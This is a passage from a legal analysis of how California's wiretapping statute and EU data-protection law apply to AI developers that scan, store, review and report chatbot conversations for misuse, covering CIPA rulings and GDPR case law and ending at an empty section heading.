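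*Javier v. Assurance IQ* (2023) concerned similar software but rejected that approach. The court asked whether the vendor was able to use the data for its own purposes, which is now known as the capability test. It reasoned that the third clause of section 631 already punishes use, so requiring use under the second clause as well would make the third redundant. It also reasoned that the judges in *Ribas* had objected to the presence of the woman's friend without asking what the friend meant to do with the conversation.

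The argument from the third clause is weaker than it looks. Even under the extension test, a stranger who taps a phone line breaks the second clause by listening and the third by selling what he heard. The vendor's conduct matters under that test only as evidence of whether the vendor is separate from its client. The argument from *Ribas* is better because the listener in that case, like the vendor, acted at one party's request and apparently for that party's benefit, but still counted as an eavesdropper.

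In practice the tests are closer than their definitions suggest, because even a plaintiff who only has to prove that a company could use the chats usually looks for evidence that it did. *Yockey v. Salesforce* concerned chat software used by the health company Kaiser. The court adopted the capability test in 2023 but dismissed the claim, because the complaint did not show that Salesforce could do anything with the chats except pass them to Kaiser. The plaintiff then added details of how Salesforce trained its AI models on such chats, and in 2024 the court let the claim proceed.

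### *Ambriz v. Google*

Google Cloud Contact Center AI answers calls to other companies' customer-service lines with a "virtual agent". When a human takes over, the software transcribes the call live and suggests replies. Misael Ambriz called Verizon, spoke to both the virtual agent and a human agent, and sued Google under section 631.

Ambriz lost at first because section 631 exempts telephone companies and their agents when they act to operate the company's services. In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin held that Google had been acting as Verizon's agent. Ambriz argued that the exemption covered only wiretapping that a phone company needed to operate its services, but Lin held that the wiretapping only had to be done for that purpose. A developer whose client is a telephone company therefore has a broad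 defence that it would not have if the client were a bank.

The amended complaint also covered calls to Hulu, GoDaddy and Home Depot, and in February 2025 Lin allowed it to proceed. Google argued that it had supplied the modern equivalent of a tape recorder and, as the law firm Goodwin recounts, that it could train its models on calls only if the client gave permission. Lin chose the capability test, for the same textual reason as *Javier*. Terms that let Google use the calls with a client's agreement supported "a plausible inference" that it had the technology to do so, as quoted in FBT Gibbons' *CIPA Litigation and the “Technological Capability” to Violate California’s Privacy Laws*. According to National Law Review's *Extension Vs. Capability* (2025), a contract forbidding the use did not remove the ability.

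Google also argued that its software had done any listening, and that software is not a "person" under the statute. According to ZwillGen's *Federal Judge Allows Google Customer Service AI Class Action to Proceed* (2025), Lin reasoned that Google is a corporation, which the law treats as a person, and that it acted through its technology. That reasoning helps a developer that runs its own chatbot, but when another business deploys the software, it makes the developer the listener.

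The case has not reached trial. The plaintiffs have filed a third amended complaint, about calls to Home Depot, Uber, Discover and Verizon. MLex's *Google says amended US complaint in wiretap case still fails* (2026) reports that Google moved to dismiss it in June, arguing mainly that these businesses had notified callers. Google filed its reply brief in September, according to MLex's *Google files reply in support of dismissing US wiretap case* (2026).

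### *Taylor v. ConverseNow* and *Valencia v. Invoca*

Eliza Taylor phoned a Domino's in Delano, California, to order a delivery. Software from ConverseNow, which handles calls for more than a thousand restaurants, answered in an automated voice with "Thank you for calling Domino's", and she gave it her name, address and credit card number. ConverseNow said on its website that its system improved by processing millions of conversations a month, and it mentioned in its privacy policy using information to improve its "advertisements, products, and services".

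ConverseNow said it was only a tool of Domino's. In *Order Denying Defendant's Motion to Dismiss* (2025), Judge Susan Illston of the US District Court for the Northern District of California adopted the capability test and relied on ConverseNow's own statements to show that it could use the calls for itself. Under her order, a vendor that can use a conversation for an outside purpose can be liable under the first or second clause, and becomes liable under the third if it then uses the information.

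ConverseNow also argued that it was the party on the other end of the calls, since Domino's sent them to its servers. Illston disagreed, because callers dialled Domino's and believed they had reached it. The federal rule might have led to a different result, because software that answers as Domino's is in much the same position as the police officer in *Pasha*, who counted as a party to the call.

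ConverseNow also told the court that nobody has a privacy interest in "pepperoni, sausage, or mushrooms". Illston held that Taylor had plausibly alleged a confidential communication under section 632 because she had given her address and card number. She distinguished a case in which customers had asked Home Depot about products and exchanges without giving financial details. A bank's customers would be in a position much closer to Taylor's. ConverseNow agreed to settle in June 2026, according to MLex's *ConverseNow settles proposed privacy class action in US over AI agents* (2026), so no court will decide whether Taylor's allegations were true.

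In *Valencia v. Invoca*, Invoca's software recorded calls between AT&T and its customers without taking part in them. It searched the calls for phrases, gauged the speakers' mood and gave AT&T dashboards and searchable transcripts. Invoca argued that it was an extension of AT&T. Bloomberg Law's *AT&T Subscribers Advance Invoca Suit Over Recorded Client Calls* (2025) reports that Judge Hernán Vera, of the federal court for the Central District of California, rejected the argument on 17 November 2025. Vera adopted the capability test, as Farley and Saladrigas explain, and also found enough in the complaint to suggest that Invoca actually used the calls for its own purposes. The decision left Invoca to defend the claims on the evidence or settle.

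Invoca had already lost a similar motion in March 2025 in *Busby v. Invoca, Inc* (2025), over calls to the television companies DISH and DirecTV. Judge James Donato of the US District Court for the Northern District of California did not choose between the tests. He noted that Invoca was a separate company from its clients and that it claimed a right to use the calls to market and enhance its own services.

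These rulings do not all support the plaintiffs equally. Taylor and the Invoca plaintiffs alleged that the vendor was using calls to improve or sell its products, so they might have won under the extension test too. *Ambriz* matters most to a developer that says it uses business traffic only to answer questions and prevent misuse, because Lin let the case continue without requiring any sign that Google had used the calls for its own purposes.

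### *Thompson v. SoundHound AI*

A lawsuit filed in late July 2026 in Alameda County, California, follows the same pattern. The plaintiff called a Chipotle restaurant and reached a voice agent run by SoundHound. According to Bleicher and Landis, she alleges that SoundHound transcribed the call live, collected her name and card number, and kept the information to improve its AI models. She is suing under sections 631, 632 and 632.7. She did not add a federal wiretapping claim, probably to keep the case in state court, where the rules on how much harm a plaintiff must show can be looser.

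Her main evidence is SoundHound's privacy policy, in which the company says it uses conversations to improve its services and shares some information with data partners. She quotes the policy to show that SoundHound was working for itself and not only for the restaurant. SoundHound presumably published these statements to comply with privacy law. Developers publish similar descriptions of their safety work, and a plaintiff could quote those too.

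That gives vendors an awkward incentive to publish less about how they use conversations, since plaintiffs then have less to put in a complaint. But silence is also risky, since Judge Koh let the Gmail litigation proceed partly because Google had allegedly departed from its own policies. Section 632 also favors vendors that callers know are present, because people who expect to be recorded cannot easily claim that the conversation was confidential.

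### Applying the tests to misuse monitoring

Suppose a customer types a question about a mortgage into her bank's assistant. The developer's model writes the answer, and the developer's classifier scores the exchange for signs of fraud, weapons-making and other misuse. The developer keeps the text for 30 days, and its staff may read it if the classifier flags it. The bank agreed to this in its contract, but the customer has not heard of the developer.

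Under the extension test, the result depends on whether safety scanning is a use for the developer's "own purposes". The plaintiff can point out that the developer wrote the usage policy, applies it to every client and may suspend the bank's account over what it finds. The manufacturer of a tape recorder, by contrast, receives no information about how the owner uses it. The bank may not want the scan and may be unable to switch it off. The developer also has its own interests in scanning, including protecting its reputation and avoiding lawsuits from victims.

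The developer can reply that the bank is paying for an assistant that will not help a customer launder money, and that the scan is part of that service. The vendors that lost in *Taylor* and *Valencia* had allegedly used calls to build or market products, whereas a scan that blocks a dangerous answer uses the conversation to handle that same conversation. The court in *Graham* allowed FullStory to capture and store everything, as long as it did so for Noom.

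Much would therefore depend on what the developer does after the scan. A developer that blocks the answer, or tells the bank that a customer seems to be planning fraud, has a good argument that it is working for the bank. The argument is weaker if the developer adds the flagged conversation to a dataset for training classifiers for all its clients, because *Taylor* treated improving the vendor's own product as an outside purpose. Federal law can favour the vendor on this point, since Judge Jenkins called a comparable use incidental to the service in *Lisota*. The developer is hardest to describe as the bank's tool when its staff read flagged chats to decide whether to ban the bank.

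A good motive would not settle whether a developer is an eavesdropper. Illston's order describes *Smith v. YETI Coolers*, in which a payment processor took shoppers' personal and financial details and used them in a fraud-prevention tool. The shoppers' claim to confidentiality survived because the judge in that case held that such details could plausibly be confidential under section 632. Preventing fraud is much closer to misuse monitoring than advertising is. However, the order's passage on the case concerns confidentiality and does not establish that preventing fraud is a vendor's "own purpose" under section 631.

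Under the capability test, the developer's access to the text matters much more than the safety scan. A developer that can read the bank's traffic and train on it is an outsider even if it never runs a classifier. Monitoring still makes it harder to avoid being treated as one. A developer could avoid this by building a system that prevents it from using the text for anything else, but if its staff can open flagged conversations, it has kept some of that ability. In *Gladstone v. Amazon Web Services* (2024), about software that analyzed calls to Capital One, a federal court in Washington noted that there was no evidence that Amazon's product was "incapable" of other uses. A vendor that wants to win at this stage may have to show that a technical barrier prevents such uses.

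A contract that bans other uses helps a developer far more under the extension test than under *Ambriz*. If the developer obeys the ban, that is good evidence under the extension test that it has no purpose of its own. But the ban does not remove the developer's ability to use the data, which is what matters under *Ambriz*. Like Google, OpenAI trains on business customers' data only if they opt in, and on Lin's reasoning that option would itself suggest that OpenAI is capable of training on the data. The law firm Wilson Sonsini advises vendors either to disable other uses and prohibit them by contract, or to announce that a third party operates the assistant, and warns that some courts may require both.

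The ban also helps the developer under the third clause. A developer that never uses what it learned cannot violate that clause, even if a court decides that its listening violated the second. A developer that monitors for misuse loses some of this protection. The third clause covers communicating the information "in any way", so if the developer was an outsider without consent, telling the police about a bank customer's threat would probably violate it. Section 631 has no emergency exception like the one in the Stored Communications Act.

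### What the violations could cost

On its website, ConverseNow mentioned millions of conversations a month in 43 states. Suppose a vendor handles one million a month and one in ten comes from California. If each California call is a violation, a single month produces 100,000 violations, and at $5,000 each the claim is worth $500 million.

The damages also depend heavily on whether an automated scan counts as a violation. Suppose 200,000 Californians each have one conversation with the bank's assistant, and the classifier flags one in a thousand. The total is $1 billion if every scan is a violation, but $1 million if only the 200 conversations that staff read are violations. Under the capability test, the larger figure is the more likely starting point, because the developer had access to all the conversations.

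Settlements are usually far below such totals but can still be large. Aiello, in *The Collapse of Capability Theory*, notes that a CIPA case against the software company Oracle settled for more than $100 million in 2024. Few AI vendors would risk a trial over an unsettled statute with this much money at stake, which is one reason the important questions remain open. A company normally cannot appeal when a judge refuses to dismiss a case, so it has to keep defending the lawsuit or settle, as ConverseNow did.

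### Reasons to read the statute narrowly

Vendors have a respectable argument from the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real doubt about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed in a case about website tracking, emphasises that people who sue under CIPA are in effect accusing ordinary companies of an offence punishable by prison. If section 631 can reasonably be read to support either test, lenity favours the extension test, because it makes fewer vendors criminals. The disagreement among federal judges in California is some evidence that the statute can be read both ways.

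Some of those judges have become frustrated with CIPA. In *Doe v. Eating Recovery Center* (2025), a case about tracking software on a clinic's website, Judge Vince Chhabria called the statute's wording a total mess and urged the legislature to rewrite it. Chhabria wrote that until then, courts should generally choose the narrower reading where the statute is ambiguous.

Lenity applies only if doubt remains after a court has considered a law's wording and purpose, and here the purpose favours the plaintiffs. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 690 (Caballero)* (2026) quotes the legislature's 1967 concern about "the development of new devices and techniques" for eavesdropping. It also helps the plaintiffs that the legislature gave phone companies, which can hear their customers' calls, an express exemption tied to running their service but wrote no similar exemption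 for software companies.

Vendors can still object that the capability test covers too much, because almost any company that stores or processes readable text for a client could use that text for itself. Taken literally, the test would make a bank's e-mail host or transcription service an eavesdropper whenever one of the bank's customers had not agreed to its presence. *Yockey* shows how judges have avoided that result by requiring plaintiffs to give specific facts about how else the vendor could use the text. But a test that depends on what a plaintiff happens to find on a vendor's website gives a company little guidance on how to build a product.

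Aiello makes a different objection, that the mere ability to misuse data may not be the concrete harm federal courts require to hear a case. If that is right, the capability test could survive in California state courts but be of little use in federal ones.

### Attempts to change CIPA

California's Senate Bill 690, introduced in March 2025, would have ended many of these lawsuits. According to the law firm Fenwick, it would have exempted conduct with a "commercial business purpose" from private lawsuits under sections 631, 632 and 632.7. The exemption would probably have covered misuse monitoring by a company selling an AI service, and might have covered training on customers' calls. The Senate passed the bill 35 to 0, but it stalled in the Assembly.

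The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 is much narrower. It concerns pen registers, devices that record who contacted whom but not what they said. WilmerHale's *CIPA Reform Signed Into Law* (2026) reports that individuals can no longer sue under the pen-register provisions over conduct on websites and apps, and that the change applies retroactively to the two years before the law takes effect. California's attorney general can still bring such cases against businesses. Sections 631, 632 and 632.7 are unchanged, so *Ambriz*, *Valencia* and *Thompson* can continue.

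Governor Newsom wants the legislature to go further than SB 690. Pan, Kiefer and Landis (2026), in *Newsom Signs SB 690 as Privacy Plaintiffs Shift to New Theories*, read his signing letter as a request to revisit the wiretapping provision. Law360's *Calif. Gov. Pushes For More In Signing Bill Limiting CIPA Suits* says the request concerns additional website-tracking claims. A reform limited to websites could protect a shop that uses analytics software but not a company that answers the shop's telephone.

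Any broader bill will face the opposition that stopped the first one. Ortiz (2026) reports in *How Silicon Valley used Main Street’s outrage against California privacy law* that a reform promoted as relief for small businesses also shielded large technology companies from lawsuits. The same criticism would apply more strongly to a general exemption for commercial purposes, since the vendors in the AI cases listen for commercial reasons almost by definition.

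### What appellate courts may decide

In January 2026, Crowell's *New Year, Same CIPA Uncertainty* described mixed results in the trial courts and a need for appellate guidance on both website analytics and generative AI. *Drummer v. CoStar*, the appeal that has attracted the most attention since, is unlikely to provide much of that guidance. The plaintiffs allege that CoStar, a property-data company, installed tracking software on its websites that collected visitors' IP addresses, the routing numbers that identify devices on the internet. The Ninth Circuit has to consider whether collecting an IP address causes enough harm to support a federal lawsuit, and whether CIPA's pen-register provisions cover it.

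The judges can answer both questions without choosing between the extension and capability tests. A ruling on harm could still affect AI cases, especially those in which a developer scanned a harmless message and did nothing with it. But a customer who gave her card number to an undisclosed company has a stronger argument that she was harmed than someone whose browser sent an IP address. The new law may also end the claim before the court rules, because the lawsuit was filed in 2025 and concerns conduct on websites.

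The Chamber of Commerce has also filed a brief in the California Court of Appeal, in *Variety Media v. Superior Court*. Federal judges who decide CIPA claims predict how California's courts would read the statute, so a state appellate opinion that addressed section 631 would carry more weight on the choice between the two tests than a Ninth Circuit decision about IP addresses. The plaintiff in *Thompson* filed in state court, so that case could eventually produce such an opinion if SoundHound does not settle first.

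## The view that monitoring must be necessary and proportionate

In the European view, a developer may scan, store and read conversations to prevent misuse, but it must justify each step and limit it to what its purpose requires. Taking part in the conversations does not exempt the developer from these requirements.

Eavesdropping laws tend to either permit or forbid monitoring of a whole conversation. A developer that counts as a party may read everything, but if it is an outsider, even a scan that stops an attack may be illegal. A proportionality rule can allow a company to run a classifier on every message but forbid it to keep the harmless ones. It also puts the burden of proof on the company. Eliza Taylor had to build her case from statements on ConverseNow's website, whereas Article 5(2) of the GDPR makes a company responsible for showing that it complied. The drawback is that a developer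 may learn that it struck the wrong balance only after it has built the system and a regulator objects.

The GDPR treats each step a developer takes with a user's conversation as a separate operation. Suppose a person in Lyon asks a chatbot for help with a bomb. A classifier scores the message, and the developer stores the conversation, has an employee read it, closes the account and calls the police. The developer may have a good justification for scanning the message but a poor one for calling the police.

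### The legitimate-interest test applied to a classifier

Misuse monitoring usually has to pass the legitimate-interest test, which has three parts: interest, necessity and balance. In *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many of the large technology companies on behalf of the whole EU, singles out children when it describes the balance.

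A legitimate interest is the easiest part to establish. In 2024 the EU Court of Justice held that an interest can be legitimate even if no statute mentions it, as long as it is lawful. The case concerned a Dutch tennis association that sold its members' details to sponsors. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, gave examples close to misuse monitoring in its Opinion 28/2024, including a system to detect fraudulent content or behaviour. The GDPR also counts the interests of third parties, so the developer can rely on the interests of potential victims, such as people whom a user's bomb might kill.

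Monitoring is necessary only if the developer could not reasonably achieve its aim just as well by less intrusive means. Training the model to refuse is less intrusive, but people find ways around it. A list of forbidden words would miss attackers who avoid those words, and would flag harmless users such as chemistry teachers. The developer also cannot scan only suspicious users, because it does not know who they are until it has scanned. A live classifier for weapons requests is therefore probably necessary. But the developer must justify each feature of the classifier in the same way. If it is looking for bomb-making instructions, it has no obvious need for the user's name or for last month's chats about a divorce.

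The balance depends on what users can expect and what may happen to them. When software scores a message and discards the result, the user loses very little. An employee who reads the chat intrudes much further, especially if a user suspected of planning a bombing was in fact writing a novel. A developer could therefore pass the test when its software scans everyone's messages, but fail it if its staff read a random sample of unflagged chats.

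Belgium's Autorité de protection des données, in *L’APD ordonnne à une application «Chatbot» de se conformer au RGPD* (2026), accepted that a chatbot company could rely on legitimate interest to train its model on ordinary conversations, partly because users could reasonably expect this. People who expect a company to learn from their chats can also reasonably expect it to check them for misuse such as bomb-making. But the developer needs stronger safeguards for monitoring, because it can lead to a ban or a police visit, while training seldom has consequences for a particular user.

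Users may also object to processing based on legitimate interest. For most purposes, a company can respect the objection by excluding that person, but if users could opt out of safety monitoring, the people it is meant to find could avoid it. A developer therefore has a good claim to the "compelling" grounds that allow it to continue processing despite an objection. It would have more trouble claiming such grounds for reusing the conversation to improve its next product.

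Opinion 28/2024 is less useful for the later steps because the Board expressly left out sensitive data, automated decisions, compatibility of purposes and impact assessments. These issues cause most of the difficulty in misuse monitoring.

### Sensitive data and suspected crimes

Article 9 of the GDPR bars companies from processing data about health, sex life, religion, political opinions and a few similar subjects unless one of ten exceptions applies, and legitimate interest is not one of them. People tell chatbots about their depression, their faith and their affairs, so a classifier that checks every message will process a great deal of this data.

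The Court read this prohibition strictly in *Meta Platforms Inc. v Bundeskartellamt*, a 2023 judgment about Facebook. When a company collects data as a block and cannot separate the sensitive items, the prohibition covers the whole set if it contains even one such item, whether or not the company was looking for sensitive information. A developer therefore cannot avoid the prohibition by arguing that its classifier is designed to detect only conversations about bombs.

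The exceptions are poorly suited to misuse monitoring. Explicit consent must be freely given, and users can withdraw it, so the person planning an attack could refuse. The exception for protecting someone's life applies only if the person whose data the company uses is incapable of consenting, and the man in Lyon is capable but unwilling. A national or EU law may permit processing for reasons of substantial public interest, but the developer needs to find such a law in each country.

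The strict reading goes too far, because it would also prohibit a chatbot from answering a question about the user's depression without explicit consent, since answering also involves processing that information. A developer might avoid this result by relying on *GC and Others v CNIL* (2019), in which several people wanted Google to remove links to pages about them. The Court held that the prohibition bound Google only within its responsibilities, powers and capabilities, which in practice meant when someone asked for removal. A developer could ask for similar treatment of sensitive details that its classifier processes incidentally. The comparison is imperfect, since a search engine links to what others have published, while a developer collects the text directly from the user.

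The Belgian regulator did not go as far as the strict reading would allow. It required explicit consent for training on sensitive conversations and gave the company four months to comply, with a penalty of €1,000 per breach for each day of delay. Its ruling on legal basis did not concern safety scanning, but it suggests that a developer who may lawfully scan text for threats is not automatically allowed to train a classifier on it.

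Under Article 10, a private company may process data on criminal convictions and offences only if EU or national law authorises it and provides safeguards. In *GC*, the Court held that information about an investigation counts as data on an offence even if nobody has proved the offence. That case concerned official proceedings. A score of 0.94 for "violence" bears little resemblance to those, but an employee's note that a user "is planning a bomb attack" is closer. A developer in Ireland has a fairly strong basis for such processing, because the Irish Data Protection Act 2018 permits it where it is necessary to prevent injury to another person. That would cover the note about the bomb attack, but not a file on users who ask how to download films illegally.

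### Keeping and reusing flagged conversations

Article 5 limits reuse as well as storage. A developer that collects a conversation for one purpose may use it only for that purpose or a compatible one.

The Court applied both limits in *Digi* (2022). Digi, a Hungarian internet and television provider, copied customers' data into a test database after a technical fault. It still had the copy more than a year later, when a hacker accessed it and told the company. The Court accepted that fixing errors could be compatible with the purpose of serving customers. But it held that Digi should have deleted the database once it had finished the tests.

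By the same reasoning, a developer is probably allowed to use a flagged conversation to correct the classifier that flagged it. If the classifier flagged a conversation about a prop bomb for a school play, for example, the developer needs the text to prevent the same mistake. Anthropic's clause on AI safety research is harder to justify this way, since research can continue indefinitely and may have little to do with the user's conversation. The company would have to show a real connection between the research and the conversation, and consider whether it could use text with personal details removed.

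Anthropic's retention periods also need separate justifications. Keeping a flagged chat for two years may be defensible if attackers return under new accounts. Keeping the score for seven years is harder to justify, because Article 5 requires personal data to be accurate and nobody can check the score once the chat is deleted. A developer could reply that it needs old scores to recognise a pattern, but then it should keep them only for serious categories or delete the link to the account.

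Before monitoring starts, the developer will nearly always have to carry out the impact assessment that Article 35 of the GDPR requires for high-risk processing. The article lists systematic evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions, and large-scale use of sensitive data. A misuse classifier on a popular chatbot fits both descriptions. The assessment must set out the purpose of the monitoring, test whether it is necessary and proportionate, and describe the safeguards. If a high risk remains, the developer must consult the regulator. The developer does not have to publish any of this, so users usually cannot tell how well the assessment was done.

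### When a score leads to a ban

Article 22 protects people from decisions made by a machine alone, if those decisions have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. Blocking one answer is unlikely to do either. Closing a paid account has a legal effect because it ends a contract. Closing a free account might have a similarly significant effect if the user keeps years of work in it.

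Automated bans of this kind are lawful only if the user explicitly consented, a law authorises them, or they are necessary for the contract. A developer that argued it could not run a safe service without instant bans would have to explain why it could not suspend the account immediately and have a person review it the next morning.

The Court's *SCHUFA* ruling of 7 December 2023 weakened a defence that companies often use, which is that a person takes the final decision. SCHUFA is a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A bank refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score, and SCHUFA would not explain how it had weighted the information. It argued that it only supplied the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank drew strongly on it. Otherwise the applicant would have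 had no protection, because the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score and SCHUFA had not formally made a decision.

*SCHUFA* applies most directly to a business deployment. If a developer tells a bank that a customer's chat scored high for fraud, and the bank closes the account because of it, the developer is in SCHUFA's position. The ruling applies less directly to a first-party service, where one company both produces the score and imposes the ban, but it still suggests that judges will ask how much the score determined the result. A reviewer who has read the conversation and regularly dismisses flags is making decisions, while one who approves 400 bans an hour is letting the score decide.

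The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took that approach in April 2023, in a case about drivers whose accounts Uber had closed after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court was not persuaded that the staff's role had been much more than symbolic and ruled for the drivers.

Users affected by a lawful automated decision can demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court added that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in terms the person can understand. Developers will worry that such explanations help attackers evade the classifier. The Court addressed a similar worry about trade secrets by letting a regulator or judge see the material and weigh the competing interests. A developer could probably tell a banned user which category and messages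 led to the ban without revealing the classifier's threshold.

### Passing a conversation to the police

The main authority on police referrals is again the Facebook judgment. In 2019, Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, prohibited the company from combining data about what people did on Facebook with data from its other services and outside websites without their consent. Meta defended the practice by citing purposes that included network security, product improvement and giving information to law enforcement. The German court asked whether the GDPR permitted combining data for those purposes.

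The Court of Justice treated network security as a serious concern but doubted that Meta needed the outside data for it. It held that preventing, detecting and prosecuting crimes could not, in principle, be a legitimate interest of a private company such as Meta, because that aim is unrelated to its economic and commercial activity. Meta could, however, pass on data for that purpose if a legal obligation made it necessary.

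The reasoning depends on whose job it is to fight crime. A developer that stops its model from explaining how to build a bomb is protecting its own product. If it gathers evidence for a prosecutor, it has taken on a public task that nobody gave it, without the rules that restrain the police. The judgment therefore still allows misuse classifiers whose purpose is to keep the service safe, but it would not allow one that a developer built mainly to find criminals for the authorities.

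Law firms have read the judgment slightly differently. Fieldfisher concludes that disclosures to the police are lawful only if a legal obligation requires them. Clifford Chance (2023) points out that the judgment left open whether a company could rely on the legitimate interests of the police as recipients. Relying on them would be odd, since the GDPR does not let public authorities rely on legitimate interest when they perform their own tasks.

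Fieldfisher's reading is probably too strict for emergencies. The GDPR has a separate legal basis for protecting someone's vital interests, meaning their life or physical safety. The Court refused to let Meta use this basis in a general and preventive way to justify collecting data about everyone, but it did not say that a company must keep quiet about a specific threat it has come across. The GDPR's preamble also describes reporting possible crimes or threats to public security in individual cases as a legitimate interest. A preamble cannot override the Court's ruling, but the two are compatible if the ruling was about systematic sharing and the preamble is about single reports.

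On that reading, the developer may tell the French police about the man in Lyon if the danger is concrete. OpenAI's April 2026 notice describes roughly that situation, an imminent and credible risk. OpenAI's privacy policy also allows disclosures to protect rights and property, which would be much harder to defend in Europe without a legal obligation. The obligation has to come from EU or national law, so a reporting duty in California or Canada would not suffice. EU law already requires hosting services to report suspected threats to life, and this duty would cover chatbots if they count as hosting. Clifford Chance thinks disclosures to police outside the EU are especially difficult, which matters to companies whose safety staff work in San Francisco.

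### Who is responsible for a business customer's traffic

OpenAI's standard data-processing addendum for businesses follows the usual pattern, with the bank as controller and OpenAI as its processor. Microsoft's terms divide the roles more openly, making Microsoft a processor when it provides the service and an independent controller when it uses personal data for certain of its own business operations.

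Under Article 28(10), a processor that decides the purposes and means of processing counts as a controller for that processing, whatever its label. If the bank asks for a fraud filter and chooses its settings, the developer is carrying out instructions. But usually the developer decides what the classifier looks for and how long to keep the text, and the bank's agreement to this in the contract looks more like acceptance than instruction. The developer is therefore probably a controller for its own safety monitoring, though it remains a processor when it answers the mortgage question.

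Similar facts decide whether a vendor is an outsider under CIPA, but the consequences differ. In California, a vendor with a separate purpose can count as an eavesdropper. In Europe, a developer with a separate purpose takes on a controller's duties. It needs its own legal basis, must respond when the bank's customers ask for their data, and must tell them it is monitoring them unless that would take disproportionate effort. The bank also needs a legal basis, because it is giving its customers' words to another company for that company's purposes. Zero data retention makes the monitoring and sharing easier to defend, but the developer still scans conversations as they happen.

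### Confidentiality and the exemption for child-abuse scanning

The EU also has a law that resembles the American wiretap statutes. Article 5(1) of the ePrivacy Directive of 2002 requires member states to bar anyone except the users from listening to, storing or otherwise intercepting communications without the users' consent. It has no exception for legitimate interests. If it covered chatbots, a developer would need consent or a special law to scan any conversation live.

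Whether the directive covers a chat with a model depends on the definition of an electronic communications service, which has included messaging apps and web-based e-mail since December 2020. The European Electronic Communications Code says these interpersonal services enable a direct exchange between a finite number of persons who choose its recipients. A model is not a person, and the Code's preamble excludes exchanges between machines. But the preamble includes conversations with a company if a human is involved on at least one side, which leaves some room to argue that a user is corresponding with OpenAI. The definition still seems to assume a service that carries messages between people, whereas OpenAI is the only recipient of the user's message. An ordinary chat with a model therefore probably falls outside the directive.

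The Code is more likely to cover a feature that lets several friends talk to each other with the model present. The Code also excludes messaging that is only a minor, ancillary part of a product. The developer could argue that this exclusion applies, but the argument becomes less convincing as more people use the feature.

Legislators have accepted that the directive hinders safety scanning. When it began to cover messaging services, companies that voluntarily searched for child sexual abuse could no longer rely on the GDPR alone. The EU passed a temporary exemption in 2021 and extended it once, but it expired on 3 April 2026 because Parliament and the member states could not agree on another extension in time. Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026) reported that the EU adopted a replacement on 23 July. The replacement, Regulation 2026/1881,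 runs until 3 April 2028, according to anoni.net community's *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026).

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation on a temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026) is the most detailed statement so far of what EU legislators consider proportionate scanning, though it probably does not apply to ordinary chats with a model. It requires an impact assessment and a consultation with the regulator for each technology. Companies must use the least intrusive technology available, keep errors as low as possible, and publish their error rates every year. Except for known images, a person must confirm a suspicion before the company reports it. The company must delete the data within 12 months. The law excludes audio and end-to-end encrypted messages. It also provides no legal basis under the GDPR, so a company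 still has to pass the legitimate-interest test or find another ground.

Developers' misuse monitoring would not meet all of these conditions. Software that scans text under the exemption must be "not able to deduce the substance of the content", and may only detect patterns that point to abuse. OpenAI uses reasoning models that work because they understand what a conversation is about. Anthropic keeps flagged chats for two years, twice the permitted maximum of 12 months. This does not make these practices illegal, since chatbot users write to the company itself, while messaging users write to each other. But a regulator looking for a benchmark for Article 5 might well start with the 12-month limit.

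Negotiators are still working on permanent rules. The anoni.net community reports that they have provisionally excluded encrypted messages. At least nine governments want to let companies search for known images, new images and attempts to groom children. Parliament wants to limit searches to known material and particular users, with approval in advance. The member states' ambassadors were due to discuss a mandate on 2 December 2026, and the next three-way meeting is set for 8 December.

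### What regulators have done about chatbots

The Italian regulator, the Garante, acted first, ordering OpenAI in March 2023 to stop processing Italians' data, which took ChatGPT offline in Italy for about a month. In November 2024 it fined the company €15 million. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024), the Garante found that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, and had not been open enough with users.

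The Court of Rome suspended the fine on 21 March 2025 and annulled it on 18 March 2026. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), written the day after the ruling, described it as overturning the substance of the regulator's decision. PPC Land, which reported on the court's full reasoning after it was published, found that the judgment rested almost entirely on one procedural point that affects how national regulators handle cross-border cases. The judgment therefore gives little guidance on whether OpenAI's training was lawful, and none on monitoring.

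The Garante also blocked the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek in January 2025. In April 2025 it fined Luka, the American company behind the companion chatbot Replika, €5 million over its legal basis for processing personal data and its failure to check users' ages. Like the Belgian order, these cases concerned training, transparency or children's access, not a misuse classifier.

Rulings may be scarce partly because the Irish regulator does much of its work informally. The Data Protection Commission describes a voluntary process in which companies discuss products with it before launch and change them in response. This can prevent harm sooner than a fine would, but it produces no judgment that users or other developers can rely on.

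In its latest intervention, the *DPC statement on AI agents* of 4 December 2026, the Data Protection Commission reports that several companies had planned to train models on private messages that their agents could reach, but have now promised not to. The regulator considers such training contrary to the GDPR, partly because the people who wrote the messages may know nothing about the agent. The statement covers only training, so a developer may still try to justify scanning an inbox for malicious instructions aimed at its agent. The same objection applies to that scan, but a scan that protects the inbox's owner and keeps no data has a far better chance of passing the balancing test.

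Human review became a European issue in September 2026, after 404 Media reported that contractors were reading and rating real ChatGPT conversations. *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026) applies the EU Court's 2025 ruling in *EDPS v SRB*. When a company collects people's data, it must tell them who will receive it. This duty depends on what the company knows about them, not on what the recipient could find out, so OpenAI cannot avoid it by hiding usernames from its reviewers. The contractors were rating answer quality, but the same reasoning covers outside staff who read flagged chats. Constantin also cites the €15 million fine as a precedent, although the Court of Rome had annulled it six months earlier.

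### The Digital Omnibus

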